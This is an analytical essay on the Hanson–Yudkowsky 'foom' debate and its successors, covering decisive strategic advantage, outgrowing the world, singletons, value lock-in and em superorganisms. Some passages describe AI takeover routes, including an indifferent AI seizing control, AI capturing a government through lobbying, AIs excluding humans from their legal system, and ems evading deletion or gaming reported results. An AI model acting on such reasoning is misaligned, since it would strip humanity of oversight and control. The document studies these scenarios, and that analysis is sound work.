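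He also objected to Yudkowsky's mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and together they usually produce exponential growth with an occasional jump. A theorist can derive growth to infinity by picking two factors that feed each other and leaving out the rest, including diminishing returns. Hanson compared the choice between flatline and foom to a start-up's business plan. The founders try many models of demand and find that nearly all predict either very slow or very fast growth. Fast growth would bring in billions, so they call the venture a great investment even if the chance of it is only one in a thousand. Investors know that a million dollars rarely turns into billions, no matter how many models predict it.

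Yudkowsky's best reply was that a trend may not outlast its causes. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, depended on engineers who thought at human speed. He asked whether it would have kept the same pace if the engineers had themselves run on the latest chips from 1970 on. Hanson offered his growth model of machine intelligence, in which wages first rise and later fall. Yudkowsky pointed out that the model makes machine workers cheaper over time but never faster, and that a hundred researchers do not achieve in a year what one researcher could in a hundred years. Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately. This concession affects how fast the whole economy would grow but does not weaken his case against a single winner.

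Hanson's case rests mostly on how easily innovations spread from one group to another. Early humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not acquire the innovations in human brains. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads, he argues, because their neighbors could watch them, trade with them and copy them.

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson works through the example he knew best, brain emulations, or "ems". While an attempt to build an em costs a trillion dollars and has a 1 percent chance of success, nobody will pay for it. Once an attempt costs less than a billion, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group produces a sane, cooperative em, the news gets out, and money pours in. Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected that rivals could use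 much of what they had already built. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leader then has to make its em cheaper. A few insights bring large savings, but most of the savings come from many small improvements. Once ems cost well below human wages, some group starts selling them for the revenue, even though sales increase the risk of leaks. Regulators and customers take months or years to adjust. The first group to build an em may not be the first to sell one, and a third group may find the cheapest way to make them. The winners might earn trillions, and the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson expected it to have competitors throughout.

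Hanson allowed, as an exception, that one group could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked if it suddenly made the last breakthrough in modeling brain cells when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages. Shulman suggested in the comments that copies of a few loyal people could also act together as a cartel. Yudkowsky commented, "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson accepted this and replied that most fooms might then be slow, so anyone who expected a fast one needed a positive argument for it.

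### The numbers they traded

Near the end of the exchange, Hanson estimated how much growth Yudkowsky's scenario required, measuring ability by something like economic output. The world has roughly 10^10 people, so he reasoned that an AI able to take over would have to be about 10^10 times as capable as one person. It would also start out far less capable than one person. He guessed that its ability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. A factor of 10^20 is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours.

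Yudkowsky rejected the figure, except perhaps for a final stage after the AI has acquired molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build machines atom by atom. He expected programmers to spend some years pushing the AI up to the critical point. He guessed that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before reaching nanotechnology, and by some more afterward. On this account, much of the early improvement happens outside the week. His correction also reflects a different idea of what a takeover requires, since he thought a sufficiently clever AI might get its first tools by ordering custom proteins from a laboratory. Hanson found it hard to believe that a week-old machine could use a few such proteins to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

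In "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky added that his argument did not depend on the rise taking only a week and would still hold if it took two years. He expected the rise to look fast to humans because of how many operations a computer can perform in a short time. A processor core running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. The speeds people would call moderate cover only a narrow part of that scale, so a process could easily be faster or slower than that. This reasoning is open to Hanson's objection about business plans, because it treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely. A count of processor cycles also leaves out the time an AI might spend waiting for a factory or a laboratory.

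The two-year version puts Hanson and Yudkowsky close together on speed. An AI that gained two to six orders of magnitude in ability over two years would double its ability between 7 and 20 times, or once every five to sixteen weeks. Output in Hanson's new economy would double every week to month. Comparing ability with output is rough, but it suggests that the two men could agree about the pace and still disagree about whether one project would get the gains.

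Secrecy also matters more if the AI's rise takes two years. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. Hanson had said earlier that he found a sudden rise so hard to accept because it would be much shorter than teams' usual leads and the time others need to react.

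### Whether improvements would spread

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what makes a lead grow. Hanson listed conditions under which the best competitor pulls far ahead. He said leads grow when success depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins help a competitor win again, and shrink when competitors share standards, need one another's products or can see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several more. The ones he thought about most included how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself.

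Hanson asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the others. Yudkowsky answered that minds with different designs cannot easily exchange what they have learned. Even two AIs running the same code, he argued, would store the idea of an apple in forms the other could not read if they had learned it separately. In 2008, AI programs shared databases of examples but almost never what they had learned from them, and he expected changes to a program's internal code to be even harder to share. AIs that understood AI theory could trade general insights, but he thought the fast rise would already have begun by then.

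He added that sharing among AIs would not save humans, because biological brains could not install the improvements and fast machines would have little reason to spend a subjective year explaining an idea to a slow human. He also thought AIs could easily cooperate to cut humans out of their legal system. This would be a disaster for humans, but the selection argument could still hold, because its competitors do not have to be human. AIs that traded only with one another could go through all the selection that Hanson describes.

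Shulman moved the disagreement onto economic ground with a small model of an em project that uses its own ems as researchers. Let *s* be the project's stock of knowledge, *h* its hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

and *e* itself rises as knowledge accumulates. If *e* is proportional to *s*, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes the growth rate ten times as high. A project that got hold of a large share of a country's computers could therefore speed up at once. Shulman expected governments to seize any such project and supply the computers themselves.

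Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that a project that makes cheap ems becomes rich, but anyone rich can pay for research. Using its own ems also costs the project the money it could have earned by renting them out. Yudkowsky replied that the project still gets its researchers at wholesale prices while others pay retail, and that this advantage compounds. James Miller, another participant, noted that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

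Hanson's point is strong if the leader rents out its best ems, because rivals can then hire the same researchers. If the leader keeps those ems to itself, it gives up rental income to maintain its lead. A company that wants profit might not accept that loss for long, but a government that wants control might.

Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. On smooth ground, nobody can win everything, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret. On steeper ground, one competitor pulls ahead of the rest unless they share. At a cliff, one more discovery can give a competitor the option of taking over even after everyone has shared. He placed nanotechnology on the steep ground and AI among the cliffs. Hanson warned that people who expect a winner to take everything will stop sharing and may bring about the war they fear. Yudkowsky thought such expectations could be self-fulfilling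 only on steep ground. At a cliff, he argued, an AI indifferent to people would compare the gains from trade with the much larger gains from taking over.

### The argument becomes one about values

Hanson's post "Two Visions of Heritage" presented the dispute as one about what the present will pass on to the future. In his vision, people inherit a store of innovations in their cells, minds and economic habits, built up gradually by competition. The store includes values, which will keep changing as it grows. People alive today can add to it and avoid disasters, but have little control beyond that. He expected future societies to respect limited property rights, if only to keep the peace. A few survivors from our time could then live comfortably on a tiny fraction of an immense future income.

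Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky a vision in which a small team of geniuses builds an AI that needs almost nothing from this store, takes over the world, and forever pursues whatever the team told it to love. Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views even poorly. He said well-meaning programmers would have the AI work out and adopt what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, rather than give it their own ideals. Hanson replied that the team would still be choosing the procedure, and that many people would see the takeover as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared the choice to offering to split a pie fairly, which he did not think anyone should equate with grabbing the whole pie.

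Their models also differ about when values stop changing. Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to alter its values by accident while it was modifying itself clumsily. Once it learned to make changes guaranteed to preserve its values, they would stay fixed. In terms of Price's equation, selection and transmission would then both stop changing values, whereas in Hanson's economy both would continue to change them.

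Yudkowsky then asked what good thing in Hanson's future would come about even if almost nobody valued it for its own sake. If there was nothing, he said, people should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he would like it to be. As an example of changed values, he suggested ems who are only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them live on. He could understand that attitude, and it did not seem terrible to him.

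The example shows that a change in values can be acceptable, but it leaves open Yudkowsky's questions of which changes would be unacceptable and what would prevent them. A defender of Hanson could instead dispute the premise and argue, as Millidge later did, that competition produced the things we value and might keep producing some of them.

Yudkowsky accepted much of the selection argument, and he thought the future without a singleton was the obviously abhorrent one. If many powers could attack one another, they would waste vast resources on defense, and most minds would degenerate into frontier settlers who grab matter to send out more settlers. Nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a distant star system. If fast self-improvement proved impossible, he wanted uploads to prevent these outcomes by setting up a constitutional order under majority control. Hanson said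 it was not obvious that people would refuse a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

### Later rounds

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. They debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. At the end, the audience was almost evenly divided. Hanson said afterwards that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are.

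In his 2013 paper on the microeconomics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky moved toward Hanson's position by treating the spread of innovations, as Hanson did, as what decides whether a takeoff is local. He argued that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country does not pull further and further ahead because poorer countries can import what richer ones have discovered. Human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. The two men still disagreed about whether the AI case would be more like that of countries or like that of humans and chimpanzees.

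After Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson restated his objection in terms of relative growth. He granted that better software may well help people write better software, but argued that if it helps everyone else nearly as much as it helps one project, that project's share of the world hardly changes. A project that isolates itself to keep its discoveries also gives up outside revenue and ideas. Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry, although industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

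*The Age of Em* compressed the case into fifteen short arguments, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In Hanson's telling, the small team and its AI would have to become better than the whole rest of the world at either innovating or stealing, and he compared the story to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. He argued that over sixty years of AI history, architecture had mattered only modestly and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He also argued that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work.

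Hanson's argument about primates challenges a central part of Yudkowsky's case. Hanson holds that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Culture may need a minimum of ability before it can accumulate, so a small difference between brains could have had enormous effects. If so, the human lead over chimpanzees is evidence of how much a population gains by pooling its discoveries, but it is little evidence of what one redesigned brain could do alone. Hanson's argument is weaker in its sourcing. A reader complained that the works he cites support him much less strongly than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a local explosion, agreed.

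AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, revived the dispute in 2017. It taught itself Go without studying human games and surpassed all earlier Go programs. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good architecture can do without accumulated human content. Hanson answered that one game shows little about how unevenly progress comes across all the tasks in an economy.

By 2025 the argument had moved further toward values. Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book rests on the claim that training cannot reliably give an AI the values its makers intend. Hanson replied that by this kind of reasoning we would also have to condemn our distant descendants, since their values will change in ways nobody chose. This is much the same disagreement as in "Two Visions of Heritage".

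### How the predictions have fared

Hanson's worst forecast was that brain emulation would arrive before hand-coded AI. In 2008 he expected emulation to take about two to six decades, and in 2014 he still wrote that ordinary software might take centuries to rival human abilities. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while AI systems already do a wide range of skilled mental work. Hanson also wrongly expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's store of facts. Yudkowsky's judgment that hand-entered sentences would not produce understanding has held up much better.

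Yudkowsky was also right about generality, since the leading AI systems are generalists. He argued that a system built only for a job like biological research would not reach humanlike performance at it, because the work draws on too many other abilities. He took Hanson to be forecasting a large population of specialized AIs instead, though he admitted that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view.

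Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted the roles of architecture and content very well. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. Developers got today's AI abilities by training fairly uniform networks on enormous amounts of text, with a limited understanding of what the networks learned. This supports Hanson's belief that a capable mind has to know a great deal. But the networks learned this content by a general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than to Cyc.

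Hanson's account of the race has aged well, although he was writing about ems. He expected many contestants, huge investments, progress that depends on hardware, and leaders who sell early for the revenue. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, commented on Muehlhauser's page that once AI began to work, money and talent would flood in, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France. Yudkowsky had pictured a much smaller enterprise. He suspected that a 1996 desktop computer might be enough for a mind of roughly human power. That was a guess about the best possible design, so the cost of existing systems does not refute it, but it was a poor guide to how people would build AI.

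Yudkowsky's prediction that AI programs would not share what they had learned has also held up poorly. Developers routinely build on trained models that others have released and train new models on the outputs of older ones. Training on outputs avoids the barrier he described, because one model can learn from another's answers without reading its internal code.

The most useful test may be a list Yudkowsky made in December 2008 of things that should not happen if he was right. One entry was an AI that does little to modify itself but keeps getting smarter at a smooth pace as its programmers push it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond. He allowed that programmers might get such a system as far as average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. Progress since then has looked a good deal like the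 first part of that entry, with people making most of the improvements over several years. His forecast of an abrupt rise applies to the stage at which an AI can do AI research well enough to redesign itself without them. No system has yet left the rest of the world behind in that way, and the world economy is nowhere near doubling every month.

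## How one fast-rising system could escape selection, and for how long

A system (an AI, or a company or government that uses one) that pulled far ahead of the rest of the world would still face selection if it had to compete for hardware, or if its copies became different from one another. To escape selection completely, it would have to take four steps, each of which removes a condition the selection argument depends on.

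1. *Gaining a lead in ability.* The system improves faster than its rivals can copy the improvements, so they no longer keep up with it.
2. *Turning the lead into control of resources.* It acquires enough chips, energy, factories or weapons to overrule everyone else combined. Other minds may still exist, but they are no longer comparable, independent competitors.
3. *Deciding who may copy.* It allots hardware and permits or forbids each new copy, so a mind can no longer spread just by being good at earning money.
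4. *Holding values fixed.* It checks each copy against a stored original and restores any that have changed. The copies then have no differences in values for selection to act on.

A system can take some of these steps and fail at others. A company might lead by a wide margin but lose its computers to its own government before it controls much else. A world government might control all copying, but its values might shift with every generation of officials. Perfect copying gives little protection by itself, since a mind that never changes can still lose its hardware to a rival.

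Bostrom calls a lead large enough for the second step a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it would let its holder take control of the world. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

### What a lead is worth

Let *L* be the leader's lead time and *T* the time ability takes to double. If the leader and its nearest rival follow the same path of exponential growth, the leader has 2^(*L*/*T*) times its rival's ability.

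| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed to be 1,000 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 20 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 10 years |
| 1 month | 64 times | 10 months |
| 1 week | about 67 million times | 10 weeks |

The formula leaves out leakage. Rivals buy the leader's products, hire its staff and read its papers, which shortens *L*. It also leaves out bottlenecks. Ability cannot keep doubling every week if each improvement needs chips that take months to make, and growth eventually reaches a limit. If ability doubles weekly for six weeks and then stops, the leader can never be more than 64 times ahead, and a rival six months behind reaches the same limit six months later.

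Ability also differs from power. A laboratory with 64 times its rival's research output does not own 64 times as many factories. Suppose the leader has 5 percent of the world's hardware. If it uses each machine 64 times as productively as everyone else, it accounts for 77 percent of the machines' total output. If it is only 1.2 times as productive, its share is about 6 percent.

For research, at least, some estimates of the doubling time are short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, reports that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If the trends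 continue until AI does as much research as people, the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

If research effort grows 25-fold a year, it doubles about every eleven weeks, and a six-month lead would mean five times as much research effort. The resulting lead in technology might be smaller. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, progress would be fast in mathematics and computer science, but slower in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

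### Growth has to be slow relative to imitation

The very large numbers in the table come from shortening the doubling time while holding the lead at six months. That is realistic only if copying does not speed up along with invention. Going from doubling every two years to doubling every month is a 24-fold acceleration. If rivals also copy 24 times faster, the six-month lead shrinks to about a week, and the leader is still only 1.2 times ahead. If copying still takes six months, the leader ends up 64 times ahead.

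Selection can therefore continue through very fast growth in calendar time, provided that rivals can copy an improvement before it has compounded many times. Hanson's em economy doubles in a week to a month and remains competitive because the rivals' engineers are also ems who think just as fast. If the one-year lead that Hanson thought possible for the first em builders lasted into an economy that doubled every month, it would amount to 12 doublings, or a factor of 4,096. His economy therefore stays competitive only if leads shrink to a few weeks as growth speeds up.

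Even slow growth does not guarantee competition. In a world where output doubled every thirty years, a country that kept all its technology secret for a century would end up ten times ahead.

### Kokotajlo's argument about soft takeoffs

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft" takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year lead in technology may have been enough to conquer the world since industrialization, though not for much of history before it. If the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff, and leads of that length are fairly common. He suggested that nobody gained such an advantage during the Industrial Revolution because spies had decades to steal from an entire economy, whereas an AI company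 might have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

Christiano replied, much as Hanson had argued, that a company that refuses to sell its innovations gives up income and falls behind companies that do sell. He accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. A government can keep secrets more easily because it can tax the whole economy to pay for a project that sells nothing.

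Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a different mistake, confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300-idea lead puts the leader less than four months ahead.

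If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate down a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. Public discoveries are like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the time gap shrinks. He concluded that the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite of his original claim, since a widely shared takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely.

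A reader asked whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Under the formula, that ability seems to depend on the ratio of the two times, *L*/*T*. In a fully shared takeoff both shrink, so the leader's advantage stays about the same. The correction is therefore a little less damaging than it looks, but it still removes the reason to expect acceleration alone to turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one.

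Kokotajlo thought two other routes were possible. If a single company did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough, because so much of the acceleration would be its own. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company capturing the United States government through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, rather than through war, probably after the company's own AI systems had taken it over. An AI that did this could take the second step without producing more than the rest of the world.

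### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also take the second step without fighting anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson begins with the effect of AI and robots that can do all human work. A country could then turn output into more labor, and labor into more output, so that its growth rate would keep rising. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. If it did happen, and countries neither traded nor copied one another, each country's output would follow

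*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. Bigger economies grow faster. Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. When the larger one has grown tenfold, it has 86 percent of the total, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 percent. The smaller economy is always the same number of years behind, but the larger one fits more and more doublings into those years.

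Because other countries can trade among themselves, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow them on its own. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson thinks the leading AI country could pass the halfway mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

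No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on suppliers in many places. Davidson doubts this dependence would stop a determined leader. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have its majority. In an economy that doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss.

He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods developed elsewhere, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. To prevent this spread after a takeoff began, a government would have to forbid its own companies some of their most profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI would earn the most by telling German workers how to build better robots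 in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power and governed through obedient AI might also try. Either would require political control that ordinary market competition tends to undermine.

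Even if a bloc succeeded, its members might still compete with each other. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. A shared ideology or binding commitments could hold them together. A single government could stop its regions from breaking away, because it already has some of the powers of a singleton.

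#### Companies, factories and the time available

A company would find this harder than a country, though Davidson considers it possible. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then to build physical capital before the monopoly ended. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it with nine months of its monopoly left, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double in about a year just after human-level AI. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

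He later revised his view in the company's favor. He decided that the relevant starting point is the AI that would exist after a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Such AI might design machines that multiply much faster.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson was overestimating how fast technology would spread. He said human engineers would take as long as ever to reverse-engineer a foreign product, so if the leader was progressing at 100 times the normal speed, the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. He also argued that leaks would become rarer because AI systems would replace the people who used to know the secrets.

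Davidson asked why copying from clues should speed up less than inventing from scratch if AI did both. Kokotajlo had been assuming that the rivals had no comparable AI, and he agreed that if they did, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

They then considered a rival whose AI was six months behind. Davidson estimated that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, all much smarter and thinking four times faster. He accepted that Germany, using the weaker AI, might well fail to copy American products in time. But once software stopped improving quickly, the rival's AI would become nearly as good. If building factories and robots still took years, the rival could catch up in that time.

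Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed mainly about whether the leader could gain more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the end of the software boom. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop a new technology, such as tiny self-copying machines, in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent. Davidson thought such rapid growth was hard to predict and that existing companies would have bargaining power. For example, ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, could wait six months and deal with the second-place company. Kokotajlo expected the leader to buy ASML, hack it or bribe its suppliers.

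Both sides of this exchange assume that the leader is willing to use its advantage against everyone else. If it lets other countries tax the factories on their soil, or sells its best AI to all buyers, it loses much of that advantage.

A country could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output only because its technology was ahead, other countries would eventually reach the same technological limits and catch up. But if it used its lead to claim 90 percent of the solar system's energy and matter, the others could match its technology and still have far fewer resources to use it on. Davidson leaves open whether a country with, say, 60 percent of world output could seize more than 60 percent of space.

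### Why Bostrom thought the escape needs a singleton

Bostrom assumes that ordinary competition would eliminate minds worth caring about and asks what could prevent it. One approach is to stop ruthlessly competitive minds from arising. Exact copying is not enough, because minds also change by learning, adding abilities and exchanging modules whose combined effects nobody can fully predict. Preventing all such changes would mean banning experiment and growth, and Bostrom considers the resulting "fossilized" world undesirable in itself.

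He suggests a gentler safeguard in a footnote. Before changing itself, an upload could give a trusted friend, or an unmodified copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if its earlier self would have disapproved. But like exact copying, this does nothing about minds that wanted from the start to multiply at any cost.

The other approach is the policy of taxes and subsidies that Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain. He adds that competitive pressure may defeat a smaller power's policy before that power falls behind. A government that expects its rivals to outcompete it may drop its protections early, so selection can affect policy before many generations have passed.

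Bostrom considers how minds with richer interests might survive a struggle among many powers. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they have permanently committed to an alliance. Coalitions preparing for war would then bargain for members, and some minds with richer interests could join the winning side on terms that guaranteed their safety forever. Bostrom points out that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how broadly he defines "singleton".

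### How a singleton could keep its values

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that once AI can do everything people do, a dominant institution could preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim this would be feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

Storage is the easiest part. An institution can store its values as complete minds, which can judge situations that no written constitution covers. It can keep copies in many places and repair damage with error-correcting codes. In the simplest such code, the chance that random faults corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies rises.

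Even a correctly stored mind can change as it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution should often return its AI workers to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and let them argue. Supervisors who know less about the work, and so have had less chance to change, could veto anything that looked disloyal.

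Voting among copies can be very effective at preventing value drift. If each of eleven copies has a 1 percent chance of drifting, and they drift independently, the chance that a majority drifts is about one in two billion. But the copies don't drift independently if a single persuasive argument can change them all. The institution could avoid such arguments, and in the extreme case stop philosophical inquiry altogether, but then it would not find out whether its values were mistaken.

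The fourth step of the escape becomes much easier once the second and third are complete, because the institution is then dominant. An institution with rivals has to use the most capable AI it can build, whereas one without rivals can choose slower systems that it understands better and devote substantial resources to testing and supervision.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that past regimes are a poor guide to how long this could last, because foreigners invaded them, their leaders died and their own soldiers turned against them. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, suggested that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI would probably make a larger difference, since a coup needs them to help or at least not to intervene.

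To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution facing a constant risk of collapse would have to keep that risk to about one in 1.4 million per year or less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could choose to stop changing altogether. They are less confident about trillions of years, though they think it more likely than not that such stability is possible if no alien civilization interferes. They also admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

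### Selection and decay inside a singleton

A singleton has no outside rivals, but selection can still act among its parts if it gives them resources according to their results. Suppose it runs a billion AI workers and each week gives more hardware to the teams with the best reported results. Some teams come to care slightly more about winning hardware, which improves their reported results. If this gives them a 1 percent advantage each week, they can grow from 1 percent of the workforce to 99 percent in about 18 years, the same time as in the earlier example of weekly generations.

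It could prevent this by restoring every worker to the same stored version after each task, but the workers would then lose what they had learned. It could try to pass on their skills without their values, which may be impossible if a mind stores the two together. Or it could keep experienced workers and supervise them closely. Each option reduces productivity somewhat, but a singleton can accept the loss because it has no competitor to take advantage of it. The greater danger is that the supervisors don't notice the change, or that the teams they supervise gain influence over them. Bostrom's singleton therefore has to regulate its internal affairs closely enough that no part of it can overturn its constitution.

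A singleton might decay even if no part of it wins out over the others. Rome and the British Empire dominated large parts of the world before they weakened and broke up. They had foreign rivals and depended on people who could rebel, so their example does not transfer easily to a singleton run by AI. But a singleton that suppressed all internal competition would lose one of the main ways institutions discover their mistakes. It would also be more uniform, so a single flaw could affect everything at once. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty in this area, because an attack that a decentralized world would survive might cripple a centralized one.

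If decay broke the singleton into several independent powers, selection could start again from whatever values those powers held. Bostrom thinks a singleton could reduce the risk of stagnation by allowing a good deal of novelty and experiment, since it could intervene later if something threatened it. Allowing this is safe only while the singleton can recognize the threat in time and remains stronger than any of its parts.

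### Breakaway colonies

Distance weakens both kinds of control. If a colony ten light-years away rebels, the home government learns of it ten years later, and a fleet needs at least ten more years to arrive, so the rebels have at least twenty years to prepare. An economy that doubles every month could double 240 times in that period, so the rebels would reach the limits of their own star system long before anyone could stop them. Whether the fleet could then defeat them would depend on how hard it is to attack a star system compared with defending one.

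Selection could be strong at the frontier of space colonization. Hanson argued in a 1998 paper that colonists who use all their resources to send out more ships reach unclaimed stars before those who stop to build something else. Even if nearly every expedition kept its original values, the descendants of a few that abandoned them to expand faster could eventually outnumber the rest.

Bostrom proposes giving each expedition a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, one of which would require it to give the same desire to any successors it made. Checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection kept falling toward zero. A singleton could also delay settling space until it had this technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that colonies could carry identical rules for settling their differences when they next met. They see no reason for distance alone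 to change values that each colony preserves exactly.

These precautions have to be in place before the ships leave. A singleton on Earth could wait for centuries, as long as it could prevent unauthorized launches. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that global coordination might become permanently impossible if many independent groups sent out expeditions first.

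## How copying can turn many rivals into a few

The selection argument depends on there being several independent competitors. Easy copying may not supply the great many that its defenders expect, because copies of one mind start out with the same aims and may have little reason to compete with one another. If they act as a group instead, a trillion minds could amount to a handful of competitors, even if no project ever pulls far ahead of the rest.

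Shulman worked this out for ems in his 2010 paper on superorganisms, the self-sacrificing groups of copies mentioned earlier.

### Why copies might stick together

A superorganism could get more work out of the same hardware. People's productivity varies with fatigue, distraction and boredom. An operator could save an em at its sharpest moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the em would first learn what it needed, and the operator would then save and copy it. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it.

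Shulman expects even larger gains from experiments. A group could teach a million copies in different ways, use the best learners as templates for the next round, and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software the same way, although most changes would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. Some discoveries would work only on the mind the group had tested, so rivals could not use them.

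Regularly deleting and replacing copies would also keep the group's aims from drifting, much as in a singleton that resets its workers. Before relying on a template, the group can test copies of it in staged situations and examine their software for signs of disloyalty.

In a market where ems earn barely enough to run, a modest advantage could decide which ems keep running. Suppose an hour on a machine costs $1, which is all a self-interested em can earn in an hour. A superorganism that gets $1.20 of work from the same machine can outbid her for it, and without hardware she stops running. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to make up most of the em population in an unregulated market.

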